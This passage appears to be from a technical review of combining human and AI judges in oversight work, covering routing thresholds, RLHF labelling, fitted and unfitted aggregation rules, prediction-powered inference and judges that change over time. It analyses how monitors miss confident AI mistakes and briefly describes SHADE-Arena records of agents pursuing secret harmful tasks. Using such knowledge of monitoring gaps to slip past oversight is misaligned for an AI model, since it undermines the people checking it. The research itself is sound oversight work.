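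In the example, the best threshold is halfway between the lowest confidence and the highest useful threshold. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the best threshold was about 0.62, which is also about halfway between the minimum of 0.5 and 0.74, where the router stopped beating the AI. So the main problem with choosing T on the test items is that it exaggerates the router's accuracy, not that it produces a bad threshold.

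A held-out split fixes this. The developer chooses T on one half of the audited items and measures accuracy on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This tests every item, but never with a threshold that the item helped to choose. With 1,918 sentences like these, the standard error of the router's gain would be about 0.6 percentage points, so a real gain of 1.6 points would probably be detectable.

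Related items must stay in the same half of the split. If two sentences come from the same chatbot answer, putting one in each half lets information leak between the halves. Shi and colleagues kept items with shared content together, fitted their thresholds on training items and measured accuracy on the rest. They also reserved two whole datasets for testing, to see whether the thresholds worked on new kinds of task. Their routers did much worse than the one in the fact-checking experiment.

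### Routing preference labels for training

Developers can also use routing to decide whether a human or an AI labels each training example. In RLHF, each label records which of two answers is better, and the developer wants the most useful training set for a limited amount of human work. The division of labels that produces the most useful set may not be the one that makes the most labels correct, because a reward model can learn a pattern from some labels and apply it to other comparisons.

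Miranda and colleagues' *Hybrid Preferences* (2025) takes this approach. As *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes it, their method predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then chooses a mixture. They tested the resulting reward models directly and by using them to pick the best of several answers, but left open whether the benefits would carry over to training a language model. *Who Should We Listen to More?* does train a language model, using human labels for selected comparisons, within a limited budget, and AI labels for the rest. It measures success by how well the trained model serves people with different preferences, so a label that is right for most people may still be a poor one for some.

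In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) look for the labels that the AI probably got wrong. A language model first labels every pair of answers, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels. The reward model then scores both answers. If the AI's preferred answer scores much higher, the method keeps the label. If the other answer scores much higher, the method reverses the label automatically. Humans label pairs from the doubtful range in between, starting with those where the reward model disagrees most with the AI's label. The developer then trains a new reward model on the improved labels and repeats the process.

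On two standard datasets, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels. Language models trained on the resulting data did better than those trained on fully human-labelled data.

A fair test of the selection method would compare it with the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs. Suppose an AI mislabels 20% of pairs. Perfect human labels on a random 7% of pairs would correct 7% of the mistakes, leaving 18.6% of all pairs mislabelled. Using the same number of labels only on mislabelled pairs would leave 13%. Even perfect selection couldn't match full human labelling by itself here. The rest of the improvement would have to come from automatic reversals and from what the reward model learns from the corrected labels.

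Human ratings aren't always the best standard for such methods. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checked several ways of labelling preferences against human-verified labels. AI labelling guided by humans agreed with the verified labels more often than humans working without AI tools did, particularly on objective tasks, where an AI can look up facts. If people work better with tools, a developer may gain more by improving the human labels than by changing which pairs humans label.

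### Confident mistakes

The threshold rule never sends humans the items on which the AI is confidently wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI made about 236 mistakes, of which around 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to humans. The AI's confidence was above the threshold on the other 125, so more than half of its mistakes reached the final verdict without any human seeing them. Even if the humans had been right about every sentence they received, the router's accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

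*RLTHF* has a similar weakness. If the AI consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model will learn to score them higher too, and its scores will strongly support the AI's mistaken labels. Humans do check a sample of the labels that look safe, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs in a set of 100,000. That may be enough to reveal a serious mismatch with what people want, but it could easily miss a bias that affects only a few per cent of pairs.

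Sending more of the confident items to ordinary raters wouldn't solve the problem. On the 1,638 sentences above the threshold, the AI was right 92.3% of the time and the committees 82.2%. If their errors were independent, the AI would be wrong in only about 28% of their disagreements, so letting the committees overrule it would add more errors than it removed. If they tended to make the same mistakes, that share would be even lower.

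These items need more careful checking, but the developer can do it on a sample. In the experiment, three trained fact-checkers provided the reference labels for each sentence. If similar fact-checkers checked a random 5% of the confident sentences (82 sentences), they would find about six AI mistakes. That would hardly change the router's accuracy, but it would let the developer estimate the error rate above the threshold with a standard error of about three percentage points.

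## Fitted and unfitted rules compared on oversight tasks

In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, a threshold beat both judges, but the researchers chose it using the same items they tested it on. Two later studies covered a much wider range of tasks, and they fitted their rules on some items and tested them on others. Both also tried a rule with no fitted parameters, so they give some direct evidence on whether fitting helps.

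### A gain of four items

Xu and colleagues tested routing on 1,586 items from eight datasets. The tasks included science questions, reading comprehension, logic puzzles, factual questions that need a web search, and three tests of whether judges could spot deceptive AI assistants. They used 40% of the items to calibrate the judges' confidence and choose thresholds, and kept the other 952 for testing. On those, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and committees of three people were right 49.9% of the time.

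The simplest of the three fitted rules, the one-threshold rule, is the threshold rule from the previous section. The two-threshold rule also requires the humans' confidence to be above a separate threshold. The third rule uses the humans only if the AI's confidence is both below its threshold and lower than theirs. The one-threshold rule was right 69.2% of the time, and the other two 69.3%.

The largest gain over the AI alone was 0.4 percentage points, or four items. For the two-threshold rule, three of the four came from the web search questions and one from the science questions. On each of the other six datasets, the rule was as accurate as the AI.

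Xu and colleagues also counted how many of the 952 test items each judge got right:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 390 | 85 |
| Humans wrong | 266 | 211 |

Routing sent the humans only 9 of the 85 items that only they got right. It gained four correct items overall, so it also sent them about five of the 266 items that only the AI got right. There are 3.1 times as many items of the second kind, so a router loses accuracy here unless it is more than 3.1 times as likely to send the humans an item that only they get right as one that only the AI gets right.

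The AI's confidence only weakly separated the items that only the AI got right (average 0.77) from those that only the humans got right (average 0.65). It was lowest, at 0.52, on items that both got wrong, where routing can't help.

A gain of four items may well be luck. If nine items changed from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, 14 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly 42% of the time. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain this small, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms. The 5.4% figure matches a calculation that ignores that the AI and the hybrid were tested on the same items. Accounting for this raises the chance to about 19%, but an 80% chance would still require about 6,500 test items.

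### Confidence on deception tasks

Confidence did not help with routing on the deception tasks. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring the AI's confidence, and the best had an AUROC of 0.52 on 306 deception items, barely above chance. Routing to humans could have helped most on these tasks, which made up 19% of the test items but contained 28 of the 85 that only the humans got right.

The answer key may be part of the problem. One of the deception datasets, SHADE-Arena, consists of records of AI agents that had a harmless task and a secret harmful one. Xu and colleagues labelled an agent as deceptive only if it completed the secret task, so an agent that tried and failed could count as honest. By this standard, 71 of the 106 records are deceptive, and a rater who called every agent deceptive would be right 67% of the time. On the test items from this dataset, the AI was right 58% of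 the time and the humans 42%. Some of the AI's confident mistakes, and some of the humans' apparent corrections, may be due to wrong labels.

### The 122 hardest test items

Xu and colleagues also tested the rules on items where the AI was least confident, using 69 for fitting and 122 for testing.

| Rule | Items right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 43 | 35.2% |
| AI alone | 46 | 37.7% |
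| Two thresholds | 44 | 36.1% |
| One threshold | 49 | 40.2% |
| One threshold plus a comparison of confidence | 51 | 41.8% |

The two-threshold rule did worse than the AI alone because of the deception tasks. The three deception datasets shared one pair of thresholds, which the researchers chose from 10,201 pairs using about 13 items. On the 17 deception test items, the rule's accuracy matched the humans' on each dataset, so it probably sent every item to the humans. They got nine of the 17 right, and the AI got 14.

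This looks like overfitting, but 122 items are too few to confirm it. Each accuracy in the table has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, and the highest and lowest accuracies differ by only 6.6 points. An item-by-item comparison is also inconclusive, because the one-threshold and two-threshold rules seem to have differed on only seven items. The one-threshold rule got six of those right, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight.

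In a separate analysis of individual ratings, Xu and colleagues found that the hybrids were significantly better than the AI, though the raw gain was less than two points. With committees, no difference was significant. On these items, they also tried an unfitted rule that followed the judge with the higher calibrated confidence. They describe its results with unassisted committees as better, but give no accuracy figure.

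### Three rules on eight safety datasets

Shi and colleagues compare fitted and unfitted rules more clearly. They had 416 people rate 3,957 items from eight datasets. For example, raters decided whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. They fitted the rules on 794 items and tested them on the other 3,163.

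Each committee had three people, and each AI model answered every question five times. The unfitted rule follows either the committee or the AI, whichever has answers that agree more, and follows the AI if there is a tie. The committee therefore overrules the AI if all three people agree and the AI's five answers don't all match. It also overrules the AI if two of the three people agree and no more than three of the AI's answers match.

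One fitted rule is a threshold on the AI's self-consistency (the share of its answers that agree). The other uses two logistic regressions to predict each judge's chance of being right from both judges' self-consistency, then follows the judge with the higher predicted chance. The researchers fitted each rule separately for each pairing of an AI model with a type of human rating, but pooled the training items from all the datasets.

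| Pairing | AI alone | Humans alone | More consistent judge (unfitted) | Threshold (fitted) | Logistic (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, unassisted humans | 64.9% | 64.6% | 65.7% | 65.1% | 64.9% |
| Sonnet, unassisted humans | 67.0% | 64.6% | 67.9% | 67.8% | 68.0% |
| Gemini, humans assisted by Gemini | 64.9% | 66.5% | 66.2% | 65.1% | 64.2% |
| Sonnet, humans assisted by Sonnet | 67.0% | 63.3% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 67.5% |

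With unassisted humans, the unfitted rule gained 0.9 percentage points over either model. The threshold rule gained 0.2 points with Gemini and 0.7 with Sonnet, while the logistic rule gained nothing with Gemini and 0.9 with Sonnet. An oracle would have gained 12 or 13 points, so the best rules achieved only about 7% of the possible gain.

Assisting the human raters did little to improve the hybrids. Gemini helped its raters by splitting each question into smaller ones and filling in the answers it was confident about. The unfitted rule beat Gemini by 1.3 points, but the assisted humans alone did slightly better. Sonnet showed its raters a list of candidate answers, and every rule did about half a point worse than with unassisted humans.

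Shi and colleagues also report a less favourable average. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing, even the best-performing rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better judge. This is compatible with the gains in the table, because the average gives small datasets about as much influence as large ones. It also compares each rule with whichever judge turned out to be better on that dataset, which a developer might not know in advance. However, picking the best rule after seeing the results overstates the rules' accuracy.

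### Why the fitted rules fell behind with Gemini

With Gemini and unassisted humans, the logistic rule chose Gemini on every question, so it missed all 418 questions that only the humans got right. The threshold rule used the humans on only 54 questions and got 15 of the 418 right. The unfitted rule got 86 right, although its net gain implies that it also overrode nearly 60 correct answers from Gemini.

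A likely reason is that the training items differed from the test items. Nearly half the training items came from Attune, the dataset about which reply a user preferred, compared with 13% of the test items. CulturalBench, a dataset of questions about different cultures, made up 39% of the test items but none of the training items. The study's overall and test results imply that Gemini was about four points more accurate than the humans on the training items, whereas it was only 0.3 points more accurate on the test items.

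The results for each dataset support this explanation. The table shows how many more questions each rule got right than the AI alone when the humans were unassisted. These counts come from rounded percentages, so they may be off by one or two.

| Rule | CulturalBench (1,227 questions) | Other seven datasets (1,936 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, unfitted | +37 | −10 |
| Gemini, threshold | +7 | 0 |
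| Gemini, logistic | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet, unfitted | +18 | +11 |
| Sonnet, threshold | +16 | +7 |
| Sonnet, logistic | +19 | +11 |

With Gemini, the unfitted rule's whole advantage came from CulturalBench. The humans were four points more accurate than Gemini on that dataset, and the fitted rules could not have captured this. On the other seven datasets, the unfitted rule did slightly worse than the fitted ones.

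Pooling the training items also caused problems on datasets that were in the training set. When Gemini assisted the humans, the logistic rule lowered accuracy on factual search questions from 89.2% to 78.3%, or 26 fewer correct answers. Without that loss, the rule would have done slightly better than Gemini overall. Gemini could search the web when it answered these questions itself, but not when it assisted the raters. On the dataset about deceptive messages, where Gemini alone was right only 42.6% of the time, the same rule improved accuracy by 3.5 points. The rule does not use the dataset as an input, so it has to treat the same level of confidence the same way in both.

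### Is this the forecast combination puzzle?

These results resemble the forecasting record in some ways. The possible gains from using confidence were small, and an unfitted rule did about as well as the fitted rules with Sonnet and better than them with Gemini. The two-threshold rule on Xu and colleagues' hardest items is an even closer match, because it had more numbers to fit than the one-threshold rule, had very little data to fit them on, and did worse.

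But random error in the estimated weights, the usual explanation for the puzzle, doesn't explain the larger study's results well. The researchers fitted one number for the threshold rule and six for the logistic rule on 794 items, so random error should do very little harm. It should also hurt the fitted rules on every dataset, yet outside CulturalBench they did better than the unfitted rule with Gemini and about as well with Sonnet. The problem with Gemini seems to have been a difference between the training and test items, which more training items of the same kind would not have fixed.

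The comparison between rules is also uncertain. With Sonnet, the threshold rule chose the AI on 77 questions where the unfitted rule chose the humans. This gained 14 correct answers and lost 21, and luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 31% of the time. The logistic rule chose the humans on 83 questions where the unfitted rule didn't. In all 83, the three people each gave a different answer. The logistic rule gained 17 correct answers and lost 16.

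The evidence is somewhat stronger with Gemini. The logistic rule gave the same verdicts as the AI, so the unfitted rule beat both by 0.9 points, with a 95% interval that excludes zero. However, Shi and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling questions, not people. Only 11 people provided all the unassisted ratings for the robot dataset, and only 13 did for another, so the interval may understate how much the results would change with different raters.

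### Weak signals limit every rule

The results of Xu and colleagues allow a rough comparison of how much accuracy is lost to a badly chosen threshold and how much to a weak confidence signal. Their fitted threshold was right 69.2% of the time. The best possible threshold, chosen on the test items themselves, was right 69.5% of the time, so perfect fitting would have added only about 0.3 points. An oracle would have been right 77.8% of the time. Better fitting would not have closed the remaining gap of 8.3 points, though some of that gap is luck that no router could exploit.

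Shi and colleagues found similar limits. The AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's and 0.64 for agreement among the humans. Confident mistakes were a particular problem on unsafe instructions to the household robot. Sonnet accepted 39 of these all five times, while the committee correctly refused them. Even a unanimous committee could only tie with Sonnet, and the unfitted rule gives ties to the AI.

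On CulturalBench, the number of answers Gemini marks as true could be a much more useful signal. Each question has four proposed answers, usually only one of them true, and the judge has to mark each as true or false. On questions where Gemini and the humans disagreed, the humans were right 187 times and Gemini 37 times when Gemini had marked more than one answer as true. When Gemini had marked exactly one, it was right 117 times and the humans 12 times. Using the humans whenever Gemini marked more than one answer as true would therefore have gained 150 questions, or 12 percentage points on this dataset, compared with 37 questions for the unfitted rule.

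The researchers found this pattern by studying the test results, so it may not help on other tasks. Another experiment in the same study suggests that such patterns can transfer poorly. Xu and colleagues had noticed, for example, that humans were better at spotting social manipulation, while AI was better at spotting suspicious links and code. Shi and colleagues turned patterns like these into written instructions for a language model, which used each question's text to choose between a human and an AI. Its choices averaged about one point below the AI alone across the eight datasets, a difference that was not statistically significant.

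Training a model to recognise its own mistakes may work better. Shi and colleagues trained a small add-on to the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B to predict whether the model's answers were right. They tested it on items from the earlier study, including two of the deception datasets. On those two, its AUROC averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the model's self-consistency. The test was small, and when they used the add-on to route the newer items, it did not consistently beat the better judge.

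They also trained a router directly on which judge had been right, using Qwen's internal activity as it read each question. Qwen was much weaker than the humans on several datasets, and the router sent 95.8% of questions to the humans. It got 13 more questions right than the humans alone, a gain of about 0.4 percentage points.

### Equal pools of human and AI votes

On a question with two possible answers, the unfitted rule of Shi and colleagues gives the same result as an equal average of the human and AI vote shares, except that the AI's answer wins ties. Neither study tests an equal average under that name. Suppose all three people say "deceptive" and four of the AI's five answers are "honest". The average share for "deceptive" is (1 + 0.2)/2, or 0.6, so both methods choose "deceptive".

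In four of the eight datasets, the questions have two possible answers. The humans and both models were each right on about 62% of these 1,400 test questions. An equal average got about six fewer right than Gemini alone and about seven more than Sonnet alone, differences of about half a percentage point or less. Averaging equally did no real harm on these tasks but didn't clearly help, even though it should work best when raters are equally accurate.

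The medical study by Zöller and colleagues is not a test of equal pooling, because its rule weighted each judge by past accuracy.

Jiyi Li (2024), in *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM via Label Aggregation*, provides a more direct test, pooling votes from people and GPT-3.5, a now very old model. Li took existing datasets of human answers to multiple-choice questions and had GPT-3.5 answer each question three times, at different levels of randomness. In one experiment, Li drew five human votes per question at random, added the three AI votes, and took the most common answer.

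Li also tried GLAD, a method that estimates each voter's ability and each question's difficulty from how the voters agree and disagree. It gives more weight to voters who seem more able, but needs no audited items. The table shows the results for four of the quizzes, and its first three columns of results use a majority vote.

| Quiz | Five people | Three AI votes | All eight votes, equal weight | All eight votes, GLAD |
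|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (30 questions) | 29% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Chinese vocabulary (24) | 46% | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| Information technology (25) | 68% | 88% | 87% | 90% |
| Medicine (36) | 57% | 75% | 79% | 82% |

The equal pool was far more accurate than the people alone, but it beat the AI only on the medicine quiz. GLAD matched or beat the equal pool on all four quizzes. One question is worth three or four percentage points on these short quizzes, so most of the differences between the pools and the AI amount to one or two questions.

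The equal pool stayed close to the AI even though people cast five of the eight votes. This is probably because people who don't know an answer spread their votes over several options, while the three AI votes usually agree. If the people split 2–1–1–1, three matching AI votes win.

This stops working when there are many more people. The full dataset for the Chinese quiz has 50 human votes per question, and the human majority was right 62.5% of the time. Adding the three AI votes raised this only to 70.8%, although the AI alone was right 95.8% of the time. Treating the crowd and the AI as two judges with equal weight would have avoided the problem. When all three AI votes agree, the AI's answer has a share of 1, which no answer from a divided crowd can match, so the pooled answer would nearly always have matched the AI's. But on a science quiz where the crowd was right 55% of the time and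 the AI 45%, the same rule would probably have made the pool less accurate than the crowd alone.

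## Combining ratings to estimate an average instead of judging single items

Many evaluations need only an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are unsafe, rather than a verdict on each answer. An AI rater that wrongly flags many safe answers is a poor judge of single answers, but it can still make the estimated share more accurate if humans also rate a random sample of the answers.

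The AI's ratings alone are not enough to estimate the share of unsafe answers, especially if unsafe answers are rare. Suppose 5% of answers are unsafe and the AI is right 90% of the time on safe and unsafe answers alike. It correctly flags 4.5% of all answers and wrongly flags another 9.5%, so its ratings give an unsafe share of 14%. Having it rate more answers wouldn't remove this error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect AI judge overstates a share below a certain level and understates one above it. For a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of answer, that level is 50%.

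### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to use such ratings without taking on their bias. Humans rate a random sample of n outputs. The AI rates the same n outputs and N others. The developer then calculates

estimate = human mean over n + λ × (AI mean over N − AI mean over n),

where λ sets how much the AI's ratings count.

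Suppose humans rate 200 answers and find 20 unsafe, or 10%. The AI flags 30 of the same 200, or 15%, including 16 of the 20 that the humans flagged. It flags only 12% of 10,000 other answers. The sample therefore seems to contain more suspicious answers than usual, and the humans' 10% is probably too high. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is

10% + 0.5 × (12% − 15%) = 8.5%.

This is lower than both the humans' 10% and the AI's 12%, so it isn't an average of the two. The AI's bias cancels out because it is the same, on average, in both groups of answers. If the AI overstates the unsafe share by an average of three percentage points in each group, the expected difference between the groups is still zero.

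The cancellation depends on humans rating a random sample of items. A threshold router sends humans the items on which the AI is unsure, so a developer can't simply reuse those ratings. The method also treats the human ratings as correct. If people tend to miss a certain kind of unsafe answer, the estimate will undercount those answers.

### The best value of λ

Let vH and vA now be the variances of the ratings themselves, not of the judges' errors, and let c be the covariance between the human and AI ratings. The variance of the estimate is

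vH/n + λ²vA(1/n + 1/N) − 2λc/n.

Setting the slope with respect to λ to zero gives

λ* = c / ((1 + n/N)vA).

In the example, c = 16/200 − 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.065, and vA = 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. Since n/N = 0.02, the best λ is 0.50.

If N is very large, the best λ gives an estimate whose variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the human-only estimate, where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI ratings. In the example, ρ is about 0.6, so the variance falls to 64% of the human-only value and the standard error falls from 2.1 percentage points to 1.7. To do as well without the AI, the developer would need 200/0.64, or about 312, human labels.

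When a developer combines verdicts on single items, a high correlation between the judges' errors makes the second judge less useful. When the developer estimates an average, the relevant correlation is between the ratings themselves, and a higher one is better. A strong negative correlation would also help, because λ would then be negative.

### Fixing λ or estimating it

The estimate is also a weighted average of the estimate from human labels alone (λ = 0) and the original prediction-powered inference estimate (λ = 1). In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) proposed estimating λ from the labelled sample rather than fixing it in advance. They wrote that the resulting intervals "always improve" on those from human labels alone, though their proof is for large samples.

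Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what happens in small ones. If the ratings are normally distributed and AI ratings are unlimited, estimating λ multiplies the variance of the human-only estimate by

(n − (n − 2)ρ²) / (n − 1).

The table compares this formula's result with the two fixed values, assuming human and AI ratings have the same variance. Human labels alone are the 100% baseline.

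| Correlation | λ = 1 | λ estimated, n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 160% | 108% | 101% | 98% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 79% | 71% | 67% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 39% | 29% | 23% | 20% |

The bottom row is another case of the forecast combination puzzle. When the AI's ratings track the humans' closely, setting λ to 1 is nearly optimal, and estimating λ does worse with fewer than about 180 human labels. But when the correlation is 0.2, setting λ to 1 raises the variance by 60%.

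Estimating λ beats using human labels alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2). A correlation of 0.2 therefore requires more than 27 labels, while the rough break-even formula given earlier for estimated weights gives 24. With 50 labels, estimating λ adds at most about 2% to the variance, and only when the AI's ratings are worthless. A developer who has at least 50 labels and doesn't know how good the AI is should usually estimate λ.

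Real ratings can require more labels than normally distributed ones. Mani and colleagues tested the method on predictions from the protein model AlphaFold that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. By the formula, four labels should have been enough for an improvement, but it took about ten.

### When estimating λ fails

In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) used more than 50,000 human-labelled answers to estimate how often language models refuse to answer. They repeatedly drew a small human-labelled sample and 1,000 answers with only AI labels, then compared each estimate with the true refusal rate. Compared with using human labels alone, estimating λ reduced the average error by about 30% for some models but increased it by as much as 20% for others.

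They suspect that the method fails when the AI gives nearly every answer the same label. The variance of the AI's ratings, vA, is then small, and because vA is the denominator of λ, a slight error in the covariance changes λ a lot. Safety evaluations could easily run into this problem, since unsafe outputs are often rare.

A weak correlation between AI and human ratings limits the benefit even with more labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used data on which of two answers people preferred, with 100 to 500 human labels. Estimating λ improved the results only marginally, because the AI's preferences correlated only weakly with the humans'. A method that first identified the comparisons on which the two tend to agree did significantly better.

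Estimating λ can also make the result look more certain than it is. The usual procedure chooses λ to minimise the variance on the labelled sample, then reports the variance from that same sample. Mani and colleagues prove that the reported variance is then always lower than the one reported for human labels alone, even when the true variance is higher. A narrower interval therefore doesn't show a developer that the AI helped. In the AlphaFold test with 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals based on human labels alone.

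### Cross-fitting and shrinkage

Cross-fitting splits the labelled sample in half, as for routing thresholds, and applies to each half the λ estimated on the other. This removes the small bias from reusing labels, and in the AlphaFold test the intervals were more reliable. But each λ is estimated from half as many labels. For normally distributed ratings, the correlation then has to exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2), so a correlation of 0.2 requires more than 54 labels instead of 27. In the AlphaFold test, the estimate still tended to be more accurate without cross-fitting, even though the intervals were too narrow.

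Eyre and Madras stabilise the estimate of λ by shrinking it towards zero. They add a positive number to its denominator and choose that number by cross-validation on the labelled sample. On the refusal data where estimating λ had increased the error by 20%, this version had about 10% less error than human labels alone. In tests with larger samples, its relative advantage over human labels alone was greatest at around 20 labels, and beyond that its results converged with those of ordinary estimation.

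All these methods give up some accuracy to avoid bias. If an AI's mistakes cancel out, the average of its ratings over a very large number of outputs is almost exactly right, while prediction-powered inference still has the random error of the human sample. In the example with 200 labels, the AI's own rate would be the better estimate if its bias were below about 1.7 percentage points, but the developer would need many human labels to establish that the bias was that small.

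When there are many rates to estimate, such as the unsafe share on each of 100 topics, data from all the topics can improve each estimate. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) describes a method that first corrects the AI's bias on each topic, then moves each result towards the AI's average for that topic. It uses data from all the topics to decide how far to move the results, and relies more on the AI's averages if they are usually close to the true rates. In the paper's large-scale tests, the method did better than human labels alone and ordinary estimation of λ.

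### How many labels an AI judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if an AI judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most 0.5. Since the saving depends on the correlation, the judge's ratings can then at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many AI ratings the developer collects.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers safely on 90 of 100 prompts, and the AI judge is wrong about 10 of the 100 answers. The most useful judge with that error rate catches all ten unsafe answers, and its ten mistakes are all false alarms. It therefore flags 20 answers, half of them wrongly, and ρ² is 0.44. If unsafe answers and the judge's mistakes become rarer together, ρ² rises towards 0.5 but doesn't exceed it.

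The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The true scores and the judge's ratings are both yes or no.
- The judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds.
- The trusted labels come from a uniform random sample of the outputs.
- The estimate is unbiased and doesn't use the content of the prompts to predict where the judge will err.

Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method.

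The second condition is easy to meet in safety evaluations. If a model is safe on 99% of prompts, the limit applies to any judge that is right 99% of the time or less, even if the judge is the more capable system. A judge that makes fewer mistakes has a higher ceiling, and one that makes half as many as the model could in principle save three-quarters of the labels. In the example with 200 answers, the AI disagreed with the humans on 18 and the humans found 20 unsafe. That ratio is 0.9, so the ceiling is 2/0.9, equivalent to having about 2.2 times as many labels. The actual gain was about 1.6 times.

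A judge that often agrees with the true labels won't necessarily reduce the number of human ratings needed. Suppose 5% of outputs are unsafe and a judge flags 5% at random. It matches the true labels 90.5% of the time and flags the right share on average, but its ratings are uncorrelated with those labels, so they save no human ratings.

In tests on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the best possible gain from yes-or-no ratings was less than twofold, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain was slightly more than twofold for a model that was five percentage points less accurate, but not for a stronger one. These models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on how capable the judge is in absolute terms. Larger savings are still possible when checking an answer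 is much easier than producing it.

### Comparing two systems

Developers often only want to know which of two systems is better. The same formula works if, on each input, they subtract one system's human score from the other's and do the same with the AI's scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of human labels saved is then about the squared correlation between these two differences.

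They tested this on six machine translation datasets, drawing 20 to 200 labelled inputs and 800 unlabelled ones. With one language model as the judge, 95% intervals based on its scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human labels alone. With few labels, though, the standard significance test can too often find differences that don't exist. Gao and colleagues suggest a permutation test instead, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to estimate how large a gap could arise by chance.

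Giving both systems the same inputs also helps. Different inputs raised the variance of the prediction-powered estimate by an average of 11% on one dataset and 167% on another.

An AI judge may help less in estimating the difference between two systems than in estimating one system's success rate. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared versions of AI agents, which tend to succeed on largely the same tasks. On two benchmarks, the median gain in effective labels was about half as large for the difference between versions as for one version's success rate.

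Each system being evaluated needs its own human-labelled sample, because it isn't safe to measure an AI judge's bias on one system and apply the same correction to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) tested a shared correction on engineering questions, and with one of its two AI judges, the correction substantially exaggerated the difference between two models.

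## When judges change and old weights go stale

The break-even numbers so far assume that the judges' error statistics stay the same after the audit. A structural break is a lasting change in those statistics that makes the old weights wrong. Auditing more items reduces estimation error, but having many old items can make a break more harmful because they outweigh the few new ones.

### What changes, and which audited items stay useful

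Old weights can become outdated when the company behind an AI rater releases a new version, or when human raters get better with practice. The same can happen when the developer starts rating different tasks or overseeing a new model whose mistakes are harder to spot.

A new mix of tasks can change the optimal weight even if no judge changes. Suppose the AI's error variance is 1 on every task, while the human's is 1 on everyday questions and 4 on coding, and their errors are uncorrelated. If 20% of items are coding, the human's average variance is 1.6 and the optimal human weight is 0.38. If 80% are coding, the variance rises to 3.4 and the weight falls to 0.23. Shi and colleagues faced a change like this when they applied their fitted rules to CulturalBench, which was absent from the rules' training items.

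An AI judge changes all at once when a new version replaces it, often on a date the developer chooses, while human raters change gradually with practice. Both changes would happen whatever weights the developer used. But if the developer trains the overseen system on the combined rating, changing the weights also changes the outputs that the judges will see next.

How much of the old audit can be reused also depends on what caused the break. If the AI judge has a new version, the developer can run it on the old audited items and refit the weight at once, because the reference answers and human ratings are still valid. This works only if the new version wasn't trained on those items. If the task mix has changed, the developer can reweight the old items to match the new proportions. If the human raters have changed with practice, they have to supply new ratings, but they can rate old items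 they haven't seen. A new overseen model takes the most work, because its outputs need new reference answers as well as new ratings.

### Raters who got better with practice

In a later wave of the fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues had people from the same pool rate the 1,918 sentences again. By then, many had practised on this task or on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Individuals working without AI help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low, their accuracy was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second wave. Practice may not explain the whole improvement, since better raters may also have been more likely to come back.

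This raises the weight of one human vote from 1.10 to 1.56 under the log-odds formula for votes. But the best verdicts stay the same in the small panels considered earlier, because the AI's vote, with a weight of 1.96, still outweighs one human vote and is still outweighed by two that agree.

The router's old threshold of 0.62 was also almost as accurate as the best one for the new ratings, and the hybrid was right 90.3% of the time, up from 89.3%. It is less clear how much the committees themselves improved. They were right on 85.8% of all sentences in the later wave, but the paper gives two figures for their first-wave accuracy, 80.6% and 84.7%, so the gain could be 5.2 or 1.1 percentage points. The later committees also had fewer ratings per sentence.

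The best form of assistance changed more. Showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations had helped in the second wave, but it made no significant difference to practised raters. Showing them everything, including the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, reduced individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The hybrid was right only 88.9% of the time with committees of these raters. Jain and colleagues call human-AI complementarity a "moving target" for this reason. A developer who kept the assistance that worked best in the earlier test would have gained no accuracy from it, and reading the evidence had slowed raters down in that test.

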